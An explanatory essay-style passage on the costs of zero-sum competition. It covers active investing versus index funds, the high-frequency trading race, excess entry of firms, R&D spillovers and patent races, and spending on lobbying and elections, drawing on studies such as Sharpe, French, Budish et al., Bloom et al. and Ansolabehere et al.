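Part of the finance industry's income comes from people who pay someone to pick shares that will beat the market. An investor who buys a share just before it soars gains what the seller would otherwise have gained, so beating the market is one of the few large activities whose zero-sum part follows from arithmetic. It is harder to say what the attempt costs and whether the money brings any other benefit.

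### Sharpe's arithmetic

In *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), the economist William Sharpe divided investors into two groups. Passive investors hold every security in a market in proportion to its value, so a company that makes up 3 per cent of the market also makes up 3 per cent of their portfolio. Index funds do roughly this. He called every other investor active.

Call the active investors' share of the market a. If active investors earn A before costs and passive investors earn P, the market's return M is the average of the two, weighted by what each group holds:

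M = aA + (1 − a)P.

Passive investors own a slice of the whole market, so before costs they earn the market return. Active investors together own the rest, so the average actively managed dollar must also earn the market return before costs. Active investors spend more on research and trading, so on average they earn less after costs. This holds in rising and falling markets, whether or not share prices are right.

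Suppose a market consists of two companies worth $50 billion each. One rises by 14 per cent and the other doesn't move, so the market returns 7 per cent. Passive investors own 40 per cent of each company, which leaves active investors with $30 billion of each. If half of the active money goes to a manager who puts $25 billion into the winner and $5 billion into the other company, the remaining active investors can own only $5 billion of the winner. The manager earns 11.7 per cent and the other active investors earn 2.3 per cent, so together they average 7 per cent, the same as the market.

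Now suppose active investors pay 0.70 per cent a year and passive investors pay 0.05 per cent. After costs, the average active investor earns 6.30 per cent and the passive investor earns 6.95 per cent. Over 30 years at those rates, $10,000 grows to about $62,500 in active hands and $75,000 in passive ones. If everyone were passive, everyone would pay 0.05 per cent, so the extra cost of active investing is

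0.60 × (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.39 per cent of the market's value a year.

Some managers can still beat the market after costs, provided they run a minority of the active money. Professionals as a group could also beat it if amateurs lost enough to them, but amateurs hold less of the market than they did. Individuals directly owned 48 per cent of American shares in 1980 and 22 per cent in 2007.

### French's estimate

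Those ownership figures come from *Presidential Address* (French, 2008), a lecture in which Kenneth French estimated the cost of trying to beat the American stock market. He added up what everyone paid to invest in American shares, then subtracted what they would have paid if they had all invested passively.

French took mutual fund fees from a database, and the costs of pension funds and other institutions from industry surveys. He estimated hedge fund fees from the records of individual funds. He measured trading costs by the revenue that brokers and dealers report to the regulator, since what investors pay to trade is income for someone else. In his passive alternative, fund investors pay what Vanguard charges for an index fund of the whole market, there are no hedge funds, and only 10 per cent of shares change hands each year. The table shows his figures for 2006 as percentages of the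 market's value.

| | Actual cost | Cost if everyone were passive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Institutions | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Hedge funds | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Trading | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

The difference came to $101.8 billion, or more than $330 for each person in the United States. From 1980 to 2006 it averaged 0.67 per cent a year. According to the Tuck School of Business, where French teaches, this reduced the average investor's cumulative return by 92 percentage points.

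The total hardly changed over those 27 years, although trading became far cheaper. Investors paid $1.46 to trade $100 of shares in 1980 and 11 cents in 2006. They responded by trading more, and the value of shares traded in a year rose from 42 to 173 per cent of the market's value. Spending on trading still fell from 0.55 to 0.21 per cent of the market's value, but higher spending on mutual funds and hedge funds offset most of the saving. In 2006 hedge fund clients paid $19.4 billion in fees, 36 per cent more than institutions paid to invest $6.2 trillion.

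This is close to what Corchón's contest model predicts when effort becomes cheaper, but the model doesn't explain all of it. Many people moved from owning a few shares directly to owning funds, and in return for the fees they got a safer portfolio.

French's figure is too low in one respect, because it leaves out what brokers earn by lending out their customers' cash. It is too high in two others. It assumes that nearly all passive investors would hold the whole market, when some would pay a little more for a portfolio that suited their taxes, and it counts fees as resources used up, though some of the money is profit for fund companies.

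### What has changed since 2006

Index funds held 13 per cent of the money in American share funds in 2006. They now hold about half of the money in American funds of all kinds, according to the Investment Company Institute, the industry's trade association. Fees have also fallen. Elm Wealth (2023), a wealth manager, put the fee gap between active and index share funds at roughly 0.6 percentage points.

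These changes allow a rough update of French's sum. If funds still own about a third of the market and half of that is active, the extra cost of mutual funds is 0.34 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.10 per cent of the market's value instead of 0.25. The total is then about 0.5 per cent if the other three items have stayed at their 2006 levels, and about 0.3 per cent if they have halved. The 0.39 per cent in the earlier example is near the middle of this range.

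The cost in dollars has nevertheless gone up, because share prices have risen so much. The American market is now worth roughly $70 trillion, and 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of that is $210 billion to $350 billion a year, or 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of GDP, compared with about 0.7 per cent in 2006. Cheaper funds have saved investors a great deal, but they have not clearly reduced the share of GDP spent on trying to beat the market.

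### How many funds lag

The best-known evidence on active funds is a scorecard from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money by licensing its indexes to index funds. In 2025, 79 per cent of active funds that buy large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index. There have been only three years in the past 25 when most of these funds beat it (Ganti, 2026, *Measuring the Managers*).

Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, found that 67 per cent of large-company funds fell behind the index in the first half of 2026. Beating it should have been easier in that period, because smaller companies did much better than the giants and a manager could get ahead by owning a few of them.

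The fund-rating firm Morningstar (2026) compares active funds, including bond and property funds, with real index funds. Just over 40 per cent of active funds survived and beat their passive rivals in the year to June 2026. Over ten years, only 25 per cent did, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026). The success rate was 33 per cent for the cheapest fifth of funds and 20 per cent for the most expensive fifth, which fits Sharpe's point that costs make the difference.

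Funds that do well seldom keep doing well for long. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues followed the large-cap funds that ranked in the top half in 2021. Only 4.5 per cent stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25 per cent expected by chance. But 49 per cent of the top half of 2023 stayed there through 2025, against an expected 25 per cent. This may not reflect skill, because the largest companies did best in all three years and a fund could stay near the top by continuing to hold them.

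These counts describe the odds for someone who picks a fund at random, not what investors lose in total. As Sharpe warned in 1991, counting funds gives a tiny fund the same weight as a huge one, while his arithmetic applies to the average dollar. In 2025, 82.5 per cent of funds that hold a broad mix of large companies trailed the S&P 500, and the average fund returned 14.3 per cent. But the average dollar in those funds earned 19.7 per cent, more than the index's return of about 18 per cent, because the biggest funds did well. By Sharpe's arithmetic, other active investors must have done worse than the index, unless the funds gained from shares outside it. French's method is therefore the better guide to total losses.

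### What the money may buy

Sharpe's arithmetic assumes that passive investors never need to trade. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, points out that they do, because the market changes. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and indexes add and drop companies. When an index fund has to buy a newly listed company, an active investor can sell it the shares at a profit. Active managers as a group can then earn more than passive ones before costs, and may be worth their fees.

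The objection is correct, but for shares the amounts are small. About 7.6 per cent of the American stock market changes in this way each year, according to Pedersen's data, which the CFA Institute quotes. In the earlier example, active investors would match passive ones only if passive investors lost 0.39 per cent of their holdings to them each year. To lose that much on 7.6 per cent turnover, passive investors would have to lose about 5 per cent on every trade. French found that a Vanguard index fund of the whole market earned within 0.04 percentage points a year of the market's return before fees, so it must have lost far less than 0.39 per cent a year.

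Bonds are different, because borrowers constantly repay old ones and issue new ones. Their turnover is near 20 per cent, so at the same fees passive investors would need to lose only 2 per cent on each trade. Over ten years, 45 per cent of active bond funds beat their passive rivals, compared with 25 per cent of all active funds, though this could have other causes. Pedersen is a principal at AQR, a firm that sells active management. French also advised a fund company, and had his own reasons to like low-cost investing.

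A more basic objection comes from Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If share prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research. People would stop doing it, and prices would stop reflecting what it could reveal. Prices must therefore be wrong often enough to cover the cost of the research that corrects them. In this view, index investors benefit from other people's research without paying for it. Interfluidity's *In praise of active investing* (2008), a reply to French, compares them to citizens who don't vote and get the same government as everyone else with less effort.

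French agreed that active investors almost certainly make prices more accurate, which helps money go to the companies that can use it best. He described his estimate as what society pays for this accuracy, and did not say whether society spends too much or too little on it. Investors may spend too little on research because each one pays the full cost of their own and gets only a small share of the wider benefit, but they may also spend too much because most of the profit from research is money that other investors lose.

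The second problem, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in 1971, is that the most profitable information isn't always the most useful to society. Suppose an investor learns today that a company will announce good results tomorrow, and buys its shares. The investor gains what the seller loses, and the price is right one day sooner, which helps almost nobody. An investor who works out that a company's main product will fail, years before its managers admit it, may stop the company from wasting a lot of money. Yet the first investor can make more money than the second.

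In *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (2016), Jennie Bai, Thomas Philippon and Alexi Savov found that since 1960, American share prices have become better at predicting companies' profits three to five years ahead, especially for companies in which institutions own more of the shares. This suggests that professional research is useful, but it doesn't show that the research is worth its cost. No one has yet measured how much less accurate prices would be if every active investor cut research by half, which is what the equal-reduction test requires.

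In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen measured managers' skill in dollars rather than by percentage return. They multiplied each fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the money it managed. A manager who beats the market by 5 per cent with $10 million makes $500,000, while one who beats it by 1 per cent with $10 billion makes $100 million. The average fund took about $3.2 million a year from the market, though more than half of the funds lost money by this measure. Skill lasted up to ten years. Investors noticed it and gave the better managers more money, until there was too much to invest well and the extra return only covered the fees.

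This explains how managers can be skilled while their customers gain nothing. Sharpe's arithmetic still holds, because most of what a skilled fund takes from the market comes from other investors. If every fund hired better analysts, the total they could take would be about the same.

### The race to trade first

Research at least adds information to the market. Trading speed is a clearer example of a race, because the firms mostly react to the same public information and compete only to react first.

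For example, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 trades in New York, while futures contracts on the same index trade in Chicago. A market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell all day, has offered to sell 1,000 of the fund's shares at $100.01. The futures price jumps, and the shares are now worth $100.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and nine other trading firms send messages to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive. If all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker's message arrives first one time in ten. The other nine times, a rival buys the shares and makes $40 at the market maker's expense.

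Every firm therefore wants to be faster than the others. If one firm buys a faster connection, it wins most of the races, but if all ten buy it, each wins as often as before. The market maker covers its losses from these races by charging everyone who trades a little more, including ordinary investors.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured the race in this pair of markets between 2005 and 2011 (*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, 2015). They found about 800 opportunities a day, worth around $75 million a year in total. A typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit on each one barely changed. In that period a company called Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made the cable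 too slow to compete.

The equal-reduction test gives an unusually clear answer here. If every firm had stayed at 2005 speeds, the same firms could have made the same profits, and New York prices would have adjusted to Chicago prices a tenth of a second later. Few if any decisions outside trading seem to depend on that tenth of a second. The goal of responding first is also open-ended, because a firm has to keep getting faster as its rivals do, whereas it could stop once it met a fixed target such as responding within a millisecond.

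Ordinary trading records show who won each race but not who lost. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill identified the losers in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022) by using the London Stock Exchange's record of all messages, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. Over 43 trading days in 2015, they found about one race a minute for each of the 100 largest companies' shares. The most common duration was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of all trading by value, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

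Each race is worth, on average, only about half of the smallest amount by which a price can move. Together they cost investors about half a cent for every $100 they trade. Extrapolated to share markets around the world, the total prize is about $5 billion a year. If six equal firms competed for it under Corchón's raffle rule, they would spend five-sixths of it, or about $4.2 billion. The extrapolation rests on a few weeks of trading in one city, and it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. Even so, the prize in the clearest race in finance is only about 2 per cent of what American investors pay to try to beat the market. Most of that money goes on research and management whose value is much harder to judge.

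Exchanges could end most of these races by changing their rules. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them in an auction, perhaps ten times a second, instead of matching them one by one. Firms would then have to compete on price, because being a millionth of a second ahead would almost never matter. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated that removing these races would cut the cost of trading shares, apart from commissions, by 17 per cent.

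## How much of the gain from new firms and research is taken from rivals?

It is easy to call the race for speed among trading firms wasteful, because the extra speed is of almost no use to anyone else. New businesses and inventions are harder to judge. Customers get something they want, but existing firms lose sales, and the newcomer's profit doesn't measure how much customers gain or how much existing firms lose. Most of a firm's gain from research can come from its rivals even when the research is worth far more to society than it costs.

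### Ten firms where one would do

A firm deciding whether to enter a market compares its expected profit with the cost of setting up. It has no reason to care whether its customers are new to the market or come from other firms. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed that too many firms may enter as a result.

In the extreme case, firms never compete on price, and customers buy the same amount at the same price however many firms there are. Suppose the firms split a gross profit of 100 equally, and each has a fixed cost of 10, such as fitting out a shop. One firm could serve everybody and keep 90. But a second firm would get 50 and keep 40, so it enters, and others follow until ten firms each get 10, which only just covers their fixed cost.

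Nine firms splitting a profit of 100 get 11.1 each. A tenth firm that spends 10 on a shop earns it back by taking 1.1 from each of the others. Customers gain nothing, and the economy has paid for another shop. The ten firms spend the whole 100 on shops, and 90 of that is waste because one shop would have served customers just as well. Tullock described the same problem with monopolies, where firms compete for the profit by spending on lobbyists.

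Mankiw and Whinston's general rule for firms that sell the same product is that one more firm changes the total value of the market by

the new firm's profit − (price − cost of making one more unit) × sales that existing firms lose.

The tenth firm makes no profit, and the others lose sales worth 10 to them, so the total falls by 10. If a newcomer takes no sales from other firms, they lose nothing, and the newcomer's own profit is the right guide to whether it should enter.

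### Lower prices and more choice

New firms usually bring prices down, which makes entry more useful than it is in the extreme case. Suppose customers would buy 80 units if the price only covered the cost of making them, and one unit fewer for every dollar above that. Each firm pays $100 to set up and then chooses how much to make, given what the others make. In the table, the customers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

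| Number of firms | Price above cost | Customers' gain | Firms' profit after set-up costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $800 | $1,500 | $2,300 |
| 3 | $20 | $1,800 | $900 | $2,700 |
| 7 | $10 | $2,450 | $0 | $2,450 |

The total is highest with three firms, but seven enter, and the seventh takes 86 per cent of its sales from the other six. Seven firms are still better than one, so a government that protected a monopoly to save on set-up costs would make things worse. More surplus firms do not always mean a larger loss. According to Mankiw and Whinston, with lower set-up costs 26 firms would enter where eight would be best, but the loss would be only 3.8 per cent of the most the market could be worth, compared with 7.8 per cent in the table.

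Very fierce price competition can leave a market with too few firms. If two firms would undercut each other until the price covered only the cost of production, neither could recover its $100. So no second firm would enter, and the total would stay at $2,300 instead of rising to $3,000.

Variety can also reverse the result. In the market where firms share a profit of 100, suppose each newcomer is a restaurant with a different cuisine, which gives customers an extra 15 of enjoyment that they don't pay for. An eleventh restaurant would add 15 at a cost of 10, but it would earn only 9.1, so it stays out and the town has too few restaurants. If the extra enjoyment is only 4, ten restaurants are too many. The right number therefore depends on how much enjoyment customers get beyond what they pay for, which can't be read from prices.

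New firms can increase the sales of existing firms, as a new restaurant might if it draws diners to a quiet street. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) shows that in that case fewer firms enter than would be best for society.

### Radio stations

Radio is a good industry for measuring excess entry, because a station costs about the same to run whether it has a thousand listeners or a million, and a new station takes many of its listeners from others. Berry and Waldfogel (1999), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, estimated how listening and advertising prices varied with the number of stations in American cities. They inferred roughly what each station cost to run from the number of stations, without seeing any accounts. If a city has 20 stations, running costs must be low enough for 20 to survive but too high for a twenty-first.

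They estimated that free entry left stations and advertisers worse off, by 45 per cent of the industry's revenue, than they would have been with the best possible number of stations. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2016) later reached a similar conclusion with a richer model in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*. They calculated that a planner who considered only stations and advertisers would close 50 to 60 per cent of the stations in most formats.

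Both figures leave out the benefit to listeners, who pay nothing for radio. Berry and Waldfogel calculated that the actual number of stations would be right if the extra programming were worth about three times as much to listeners as the extra listeners were worth to advertisers. In an earlier version of *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, advertisers paid 4.5 cents for an hour of one person's listening, so the extra programming would have to be worth roughly 14 cents an hour to each listener. A city's first jazz station seems likely to be worth that much to its listeners, but a fifth station playing the same hits does not.

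There is no similar estimate for new firms in general. The 45 per cent figure should not be applied to other industries, because few have such nearly fixed costs or customers who pay nothing.

### How rivals' research helps and harms

Research has the same two effects as entry, but the benefit to others can be much larger. When a firm invents a better battery, its competitors lose customers. Other firms also learn from the invention, perhaps by reading the patent or hiring the engineers, and can use it in their own products. Economists call this a knowledge spillover. A firm that makes both batteries and cars may lose battery customers and also use the invention in its cars, so simply comparing its results with other firms' research would not separate the two effects.

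*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates the benefits of a firm's research to other firms from the harm to its rivals by measuring how close firms are in two ways. Firms are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in the market if they sell in the same industries. A firm should gain from research by companies close to it in technology and lose from research by companies close to it in the market.

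The closeness measure is a kind of correlation, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical patterns. Suppose a carmaker has 80 per cent of its patents in batteries and 20 per cent in motors, while a maker of power tools has half in each. Their closeness in technology is

(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (√(0.8² + 0.2²) × √(0.5² + 0.5²)) ≈ 0.86.

The carmaker and the toolmaker have a market closeness of 0, because one sells only cars and the other only tools. If the toolmaker adds $100 million to its research, the method adds $86 million to the pool of research the carmaker can learn from and nothing to the pool that threatens the carmaker's sales.

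Bloom and colleagues did this for every pair of 705 listed American firms, using data from the early 1980s to 2001, and tested how each firm's market value, patents and productivity moved with its two pools. A boom in mobile phones, for example, would raise both research and profits at all the firms that worked on phones, which could make it look as though one firm's research had raised another's profits. To address this, they used changes in federal and state tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others for reasons unrelated to such booms.

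Research took business from rivals, but its spillovers to other firms were larger. An extra $100 in a firm's accumulated research raised its own output by about $21 a year (the private return) and the whole economy's output by $55 (the social return).

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. The social return was 57.7 per cent and the private return had fallen to 13.6 per cent, so the ratio between them was about four to one. They calculated the two returns as

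private: 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6 per cent

social: 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 per cent.

The 2.345 is the typical firm's yearly output divided by its accumulated research. When a firm's own research rises by 1 per cent, its output rises by 0.015 per cent. The same rise in research by firms with similar technology raises its output by 0.231 per cent. A 1 per cent rise in research by firms in the same markets lowers its market value by 0.086 per cent, and Lucking and colleagues assumed that half of this loss came from lower output and half from lower prices.

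Under these formulas, a firm that spends an extra $100 on research gains $13.60 a year. Of that, $3.50 comes from its own higher productivity and $10.10, or 74 per cent, is output that its rivals lose. With the 2013 estimates, the share taken from rivals is about half.

The 74 per cent is almost the same as the share of statin advertising's effect that cancels out, but the result of the equal-reduction test is very different for research. If all firms cut research equally, each would recover the sales it had been losing to rivals, but firms using similar technology would lose $54 a year for every $100 cut, with no matching gain to anyone else.

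The exact figures depend on the strong assumptions that all firms are the same size and equally connected to one another, and that the estimated effects are causal. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) found that the estimated effect of spillovers on firms' market value fell by two-thirds when the estimate relied only on the tax credits, though the effect on productivity did not fall. Bloom and colleagues also found that research by smaller firms had lower social returns, because those firms tend to work in technological niches where few others can use what they learn.

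### Patent races and duplicated projects

Several teams may be trying to make the same discovery, but only the first to succeed gets the patent. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. Bell got the patent, but without him the telephone would probably have arrived at about the same time. The winner of a race like this collects the full value of the patent, while society gains only the value of having the invention sooner.

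Races also affect how many teams take part. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million. Each laboratory that looks for the invention spends $20 million and has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. If several succeed, each is equally likely to have been first. The last two columns show society's expected gain, in millions of dollars, for an invention worth only as much as the patent and for one worth ten times as much.

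| Laboratories | Chance that at least one succeeds | Each laboratory's expected profit | Society's gain if the invention is worth 100 | Society's gain if it is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 30 | 480 |
| 2 | 75% | 17.5 | 35 | 710 |
| 3 | 88% | 9.2 | 28 | 815 |
| 4 | 94% | 3.4 | 14 | 858 |
| 5 | 97% | −0.6 | −3 | 869 |
| 6 | 98% | −3.6 | −22 | 864 |

Four laboratories enter in either case, because a fifth would expect to lose money. If the invention is worth 100, two would have been best, and the other two mostly duplicate their work. If it is worth 1,000, a fifth would be worth paying for, even though it would reduce the other four's chances of winning.

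Drug development looks more like a race than a series of imitations. In *The Economics of Follow-On Drug Research and Development* (2004), Joseph DiMasi and Cherie Paquette studied drugs that work the same way as an earlier one, which critics call "me-too" drugs. The first drug in a new class had the market to itself for a median of 10.2 years in the 1970s but 1.2 years in the late 1990s. Most of the later drugs in recent classes were already in clinical trials when regulators approved the first, so their makers could not have been copying a proven success.

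Some of this work added little, but American regulators gave about a third of the later drugs a priority rating, which they reserve for drugs that seem to offer an advance. The fifth statin on the American market, atorvastatin, lowered cholesterol more than the earlier ones at the usual doses. Later drugs also help patients who cannot tolerate the first one and may bring down its price.

Competing drug companies also learn from one another. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson found that research spending at ten large drug companies did not respond closely to rivals' spending, the way it would in a race where the winner takes everything. A company's research was more productive when its rivals' research was going well. In *Trials and Terminations* (2021), Joshua Krieger found that companies were more than twice as likely to abandon a project after the failure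 of a competitor's drug that used the same technology and was for the same disease. Without that news, they might have spent years finding out the same thing.

Academic scientists race each other too, but for credit. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied these races in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams submit their results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing them, so Hill and Stein could see from its records when two teams had unknowingly worked on the same protein and which finished first.

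In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race to publish were penalised less than most scientists feared. The losing team's paper was 18 per cent less likely to appear in a leading journal and received about 20 per cent fewer citations. It therefore got around 45 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, whereas it would have got none in a winner-takes-all race. This may be partly because a second, independent result is a useful check on the first.

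The fear of losing still affects the work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein showed that the proteins that looked most important attracted the most competition, and that scientists finished their structures faster and less accurately. The archive scores each structure's quality by objective measures, so this result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the papers. The pattern was weaker among scientists in large publicly funded consortia, whose jobs depend less on publishing first. Racing therefore caused some of the loss in accuracy, which was greatest for the most important proteins, and the difficulty of studying those proteins can't explain all of it.

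### Why contested research can still be underfunded

Rivalry leads firms to spend too much on research, and spillovers lead them to spend too little. Looking at the whole economy is one way to see which effect is larger. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2020) began by imagining that a country stopped all research for one year and then resumed where it had left off. The country would save a year's research spending but reach every later level of income a year late.

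If research is responsible for growth in income per person of g a year, missing a year of it makes the country poorer by g in every year that follows. At a discount rate of r, that loss is worth g/r of a year's income today. Dividing it by the share of income that the country spends on research, s, gives the benefit per dollar:

(g/r)/s = (0.018/0.05)/0.027 ≈ 13.3.

In the United States, income per person has grown by about 1.8 per cent a year and research spending has been about 2.7 per cent of GDP. A dollar spent on research therefore produces about $13 of benefits.

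This calculation accounts for business stealing and duplicated research without measuring either. Research spending includes the cost of every failed project and every laboratory that came second. When one firm's new product takes sales from another, national income rises only by the first firm's gain minus the second firm's loss, so the transfer is not counted as a gain.

The assumption that research causes all growth is generous. Companies also have to buy new machines to use new ideas, and counting that investment as a cost reduces the benefit to between $4 and $5.30 per dollar. If half of growth would have happened without any of this spending, because workers find better methods on the job, the lower figure falls to $2. Allowing for an average delay of 20 years before research brings benefits, without the other corrections, gives $4.90. Other corrections raise the estimate, since official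 statistics understate improvements in products and mostly miss the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers consider $5 a conservative figure.

The next dollar spent on research may do less good than the average dollar, because teams duplicate more of one another's work as more of them take on the same problems, and good ideas may become harder to find. But if the average benefit is $5 per dollar, spending more would be worthwhile even if the next dollar did only a quarter as much good, or $1.25. The estimates by Bloom and colleagues, which concern additional research, also show a social return well above the private one.

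Taking business from rivals may even help to correct the shortage of research. Lucking and colleagues estimate that a firm would earn a return of only about 3.5 per cent on extra research if it could not take sales from rivals. It would probably then do much less research. The prospect of beating a competitor gives firms a reason to do work that mostly benefits others. The evidence suggests that firms do too little research, even though it would look like one of the most wasteful things they do if judged only by how hard they compete or how much of their gain comes from one another.

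## How much is spent on competing for government favours?

Firms can learn from a rival's better battery even if it takes sales from them, but they usually learn nothing useful when a rival wins a subsidy or contract by hiring a better-connected lobbyist. By Tullock's reasoning, firms might spend nearly as much to win a favour as it is worth, but the sums they report spending are tiny compared with what governments hand out.

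### Recorded spending

Companies, unions and other organisations spent a reported $5.08 billion on lobbying the American federal government in 2025. That was 11 per cent more than in 2024 after inflation, the largest rise since quarterly reporting began in 2008. Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, put the total at about $5.3 billion and found that filings about trade rose by 42 per cent. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* (2026) links the increase to unpredictable federal policy, which gives companies a reason to seek relief from tariffs.

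Elections cost more. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk leads US midterm election donations with nearly $500 million* (2026) reports that OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics, projects record spending of $11.9 billion on the 2026 midterms, about 30 per cent above 2022. AdImpact, an advertising tracker, projected $11.6 billion of political advertising in the same cycle. The two figures overlap, so adding them would count much of the money twice.

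Spending totals for federal elections cover two years, so the elections cost roughly $6 billion a year. Together with lobbying, that is about 0.03 per cent of American GDP, compared with 1.6 per cent for advertising.

Europe has no comparable total. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated that the 162 companies and trade associations with the largest declared budgets together spend about €343 million a year on lobbying European Union institutions. That figure leaves out the many smaller organisations that lobby in Brussels, and all lobbying of national governments. Elections in Europe are much cheaper, partly because the law limits spending. A party that stands in every seat in Great Britain may spend at most about £34 million on its national campaign.

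Disclosure filings leave out a good deal of the spending on political influence. The American filings cover only federal lobbying, and New York State alone recorded another $384.5 million in 2025, according to the Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government's *Preliminary Lobbying Spending Reaches New Pinnacle, Up Nearly 2%* (2026). Consultants who advise a company on politics but spend little time contacting officials need not register, and companies need not report what they give to think tanks. OpenSecrets estimates more than $1.5 billion in "dark money" for the midterms, meaning contributions whose original source is hidden, according to Outlook India's *US Midterms* (2026). Totals from the filings can also be too high, because a client and the lobbying firm it hires may both report the same fee.

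### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns then cost about $200 million, while federal spending and regulation involved hundreds of billions. *Why is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found the same gap three decades later. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement.

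In 1985 the House of Representatives voted 267 to 146 to keep the sugar subsidy, after sugar producers had contributed $192,000. By one estimate, the House would have voted the subsidy down by 210 to 203 without those contributions. The subsidy was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years, or about $26,000 for each dollar contributed. In the raffle contest, two lobbies competing for $5 billion would spend $1.25 billion each.

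One reason they spend less is free-riding. A subsidy for an industry goes to every firm in it, including those that paid nothing for the lobbying. Suppose two industries of ten equal firms compete for a prize of 100, which the winning industry splits equally. Each firm weighs the cost of lobbying against its own share of 10, so each industry spends 2.5 in total. If each industry were a single firm, it would spend 25. Large firms and trade associations reduce the problem but don't remove it. Free-riding is a weaker explanation for defence, since a contract usually goes to one company.

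Contributions may also achieve very little. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions from political action committees (PACs), which collect donations for a company, union or cause, changed how members of Congress voted. In three out of four cases, the studies found no significant effect in the expected direction. The researchers then analysed House members' scores, out of 100, for their votes on bills that mattered to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member's score only with that member's scores in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

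The return on election spending is just as uncertain. According to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026), an analysis of federal filings, only 44 per cent of the $3.2 billion that outside groups spent on general-election races in 2026 backed the winner. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, but groups often support candidates who would probably win anyway.

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most campaign money is more like a charitable donation than an investment. In 2000 about 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each, which is too little to buy a subsidy. In their view, donors give because they care about the result and enjoy taking part. If donors were buying favours, campaign spending should grow with government spending. In elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000, it instead grew in line with personal income, and state spending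 had no separate effect.

This account fits today's elections less well. Court rulings in 2010 allowed super PACs to raise unlimited sums as long as they did not coordinate with candidates. By mid-October 2026 the 40 biggest donors had given $2.4 billion, equal to about a quarter of everything spent on the midterms by then. Total spending is still about 0.04 per cent of GDP, the same share of national income that Ansolabehere and colleagues found for 2000, so richer donors have changed who pays for campaigns more than how much is spent relative to the economy.

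The donation theory was not meant to explain lobbying, on which interest groups spent ten times as much as on PAC contributions in 1997 and 1998. Hidden costs may explain part of the gap for lobbying. Lobbying reports would not have included what Krueger's manufacturers spent on useless factories to qualify for import licences. They would also leave out the extra cost to a defence contractor of spreading its plants across many congressional districts so that more politicians have a reason to protect its contracts.

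### What lobbying returns to those who pay for it

The sugar calculation attributes the whole subsidy to the contributions, but a proper estimate has to account for what would have happened without them. To address this, Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tracked 538 energy proposals from bill to bill through Congress in 2007 and 2008. Only 45 became law. Kang grouped the biggest lobbying spenders into coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy, and modelled how much each group would spend to change a proposal's chances of becoming law, given what the others spent.

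Lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. The groups still made a net gain of $1.37 to $1.52 for each dollar they spent, because the proposals were worth so much to them. The average proposal was worth about $800 million to the coal group, which spent around $290,000 on each one it lobbied on. It had to improve its chances of getting the outcome it wanted by only 0.04 percentage points to recover that spending.

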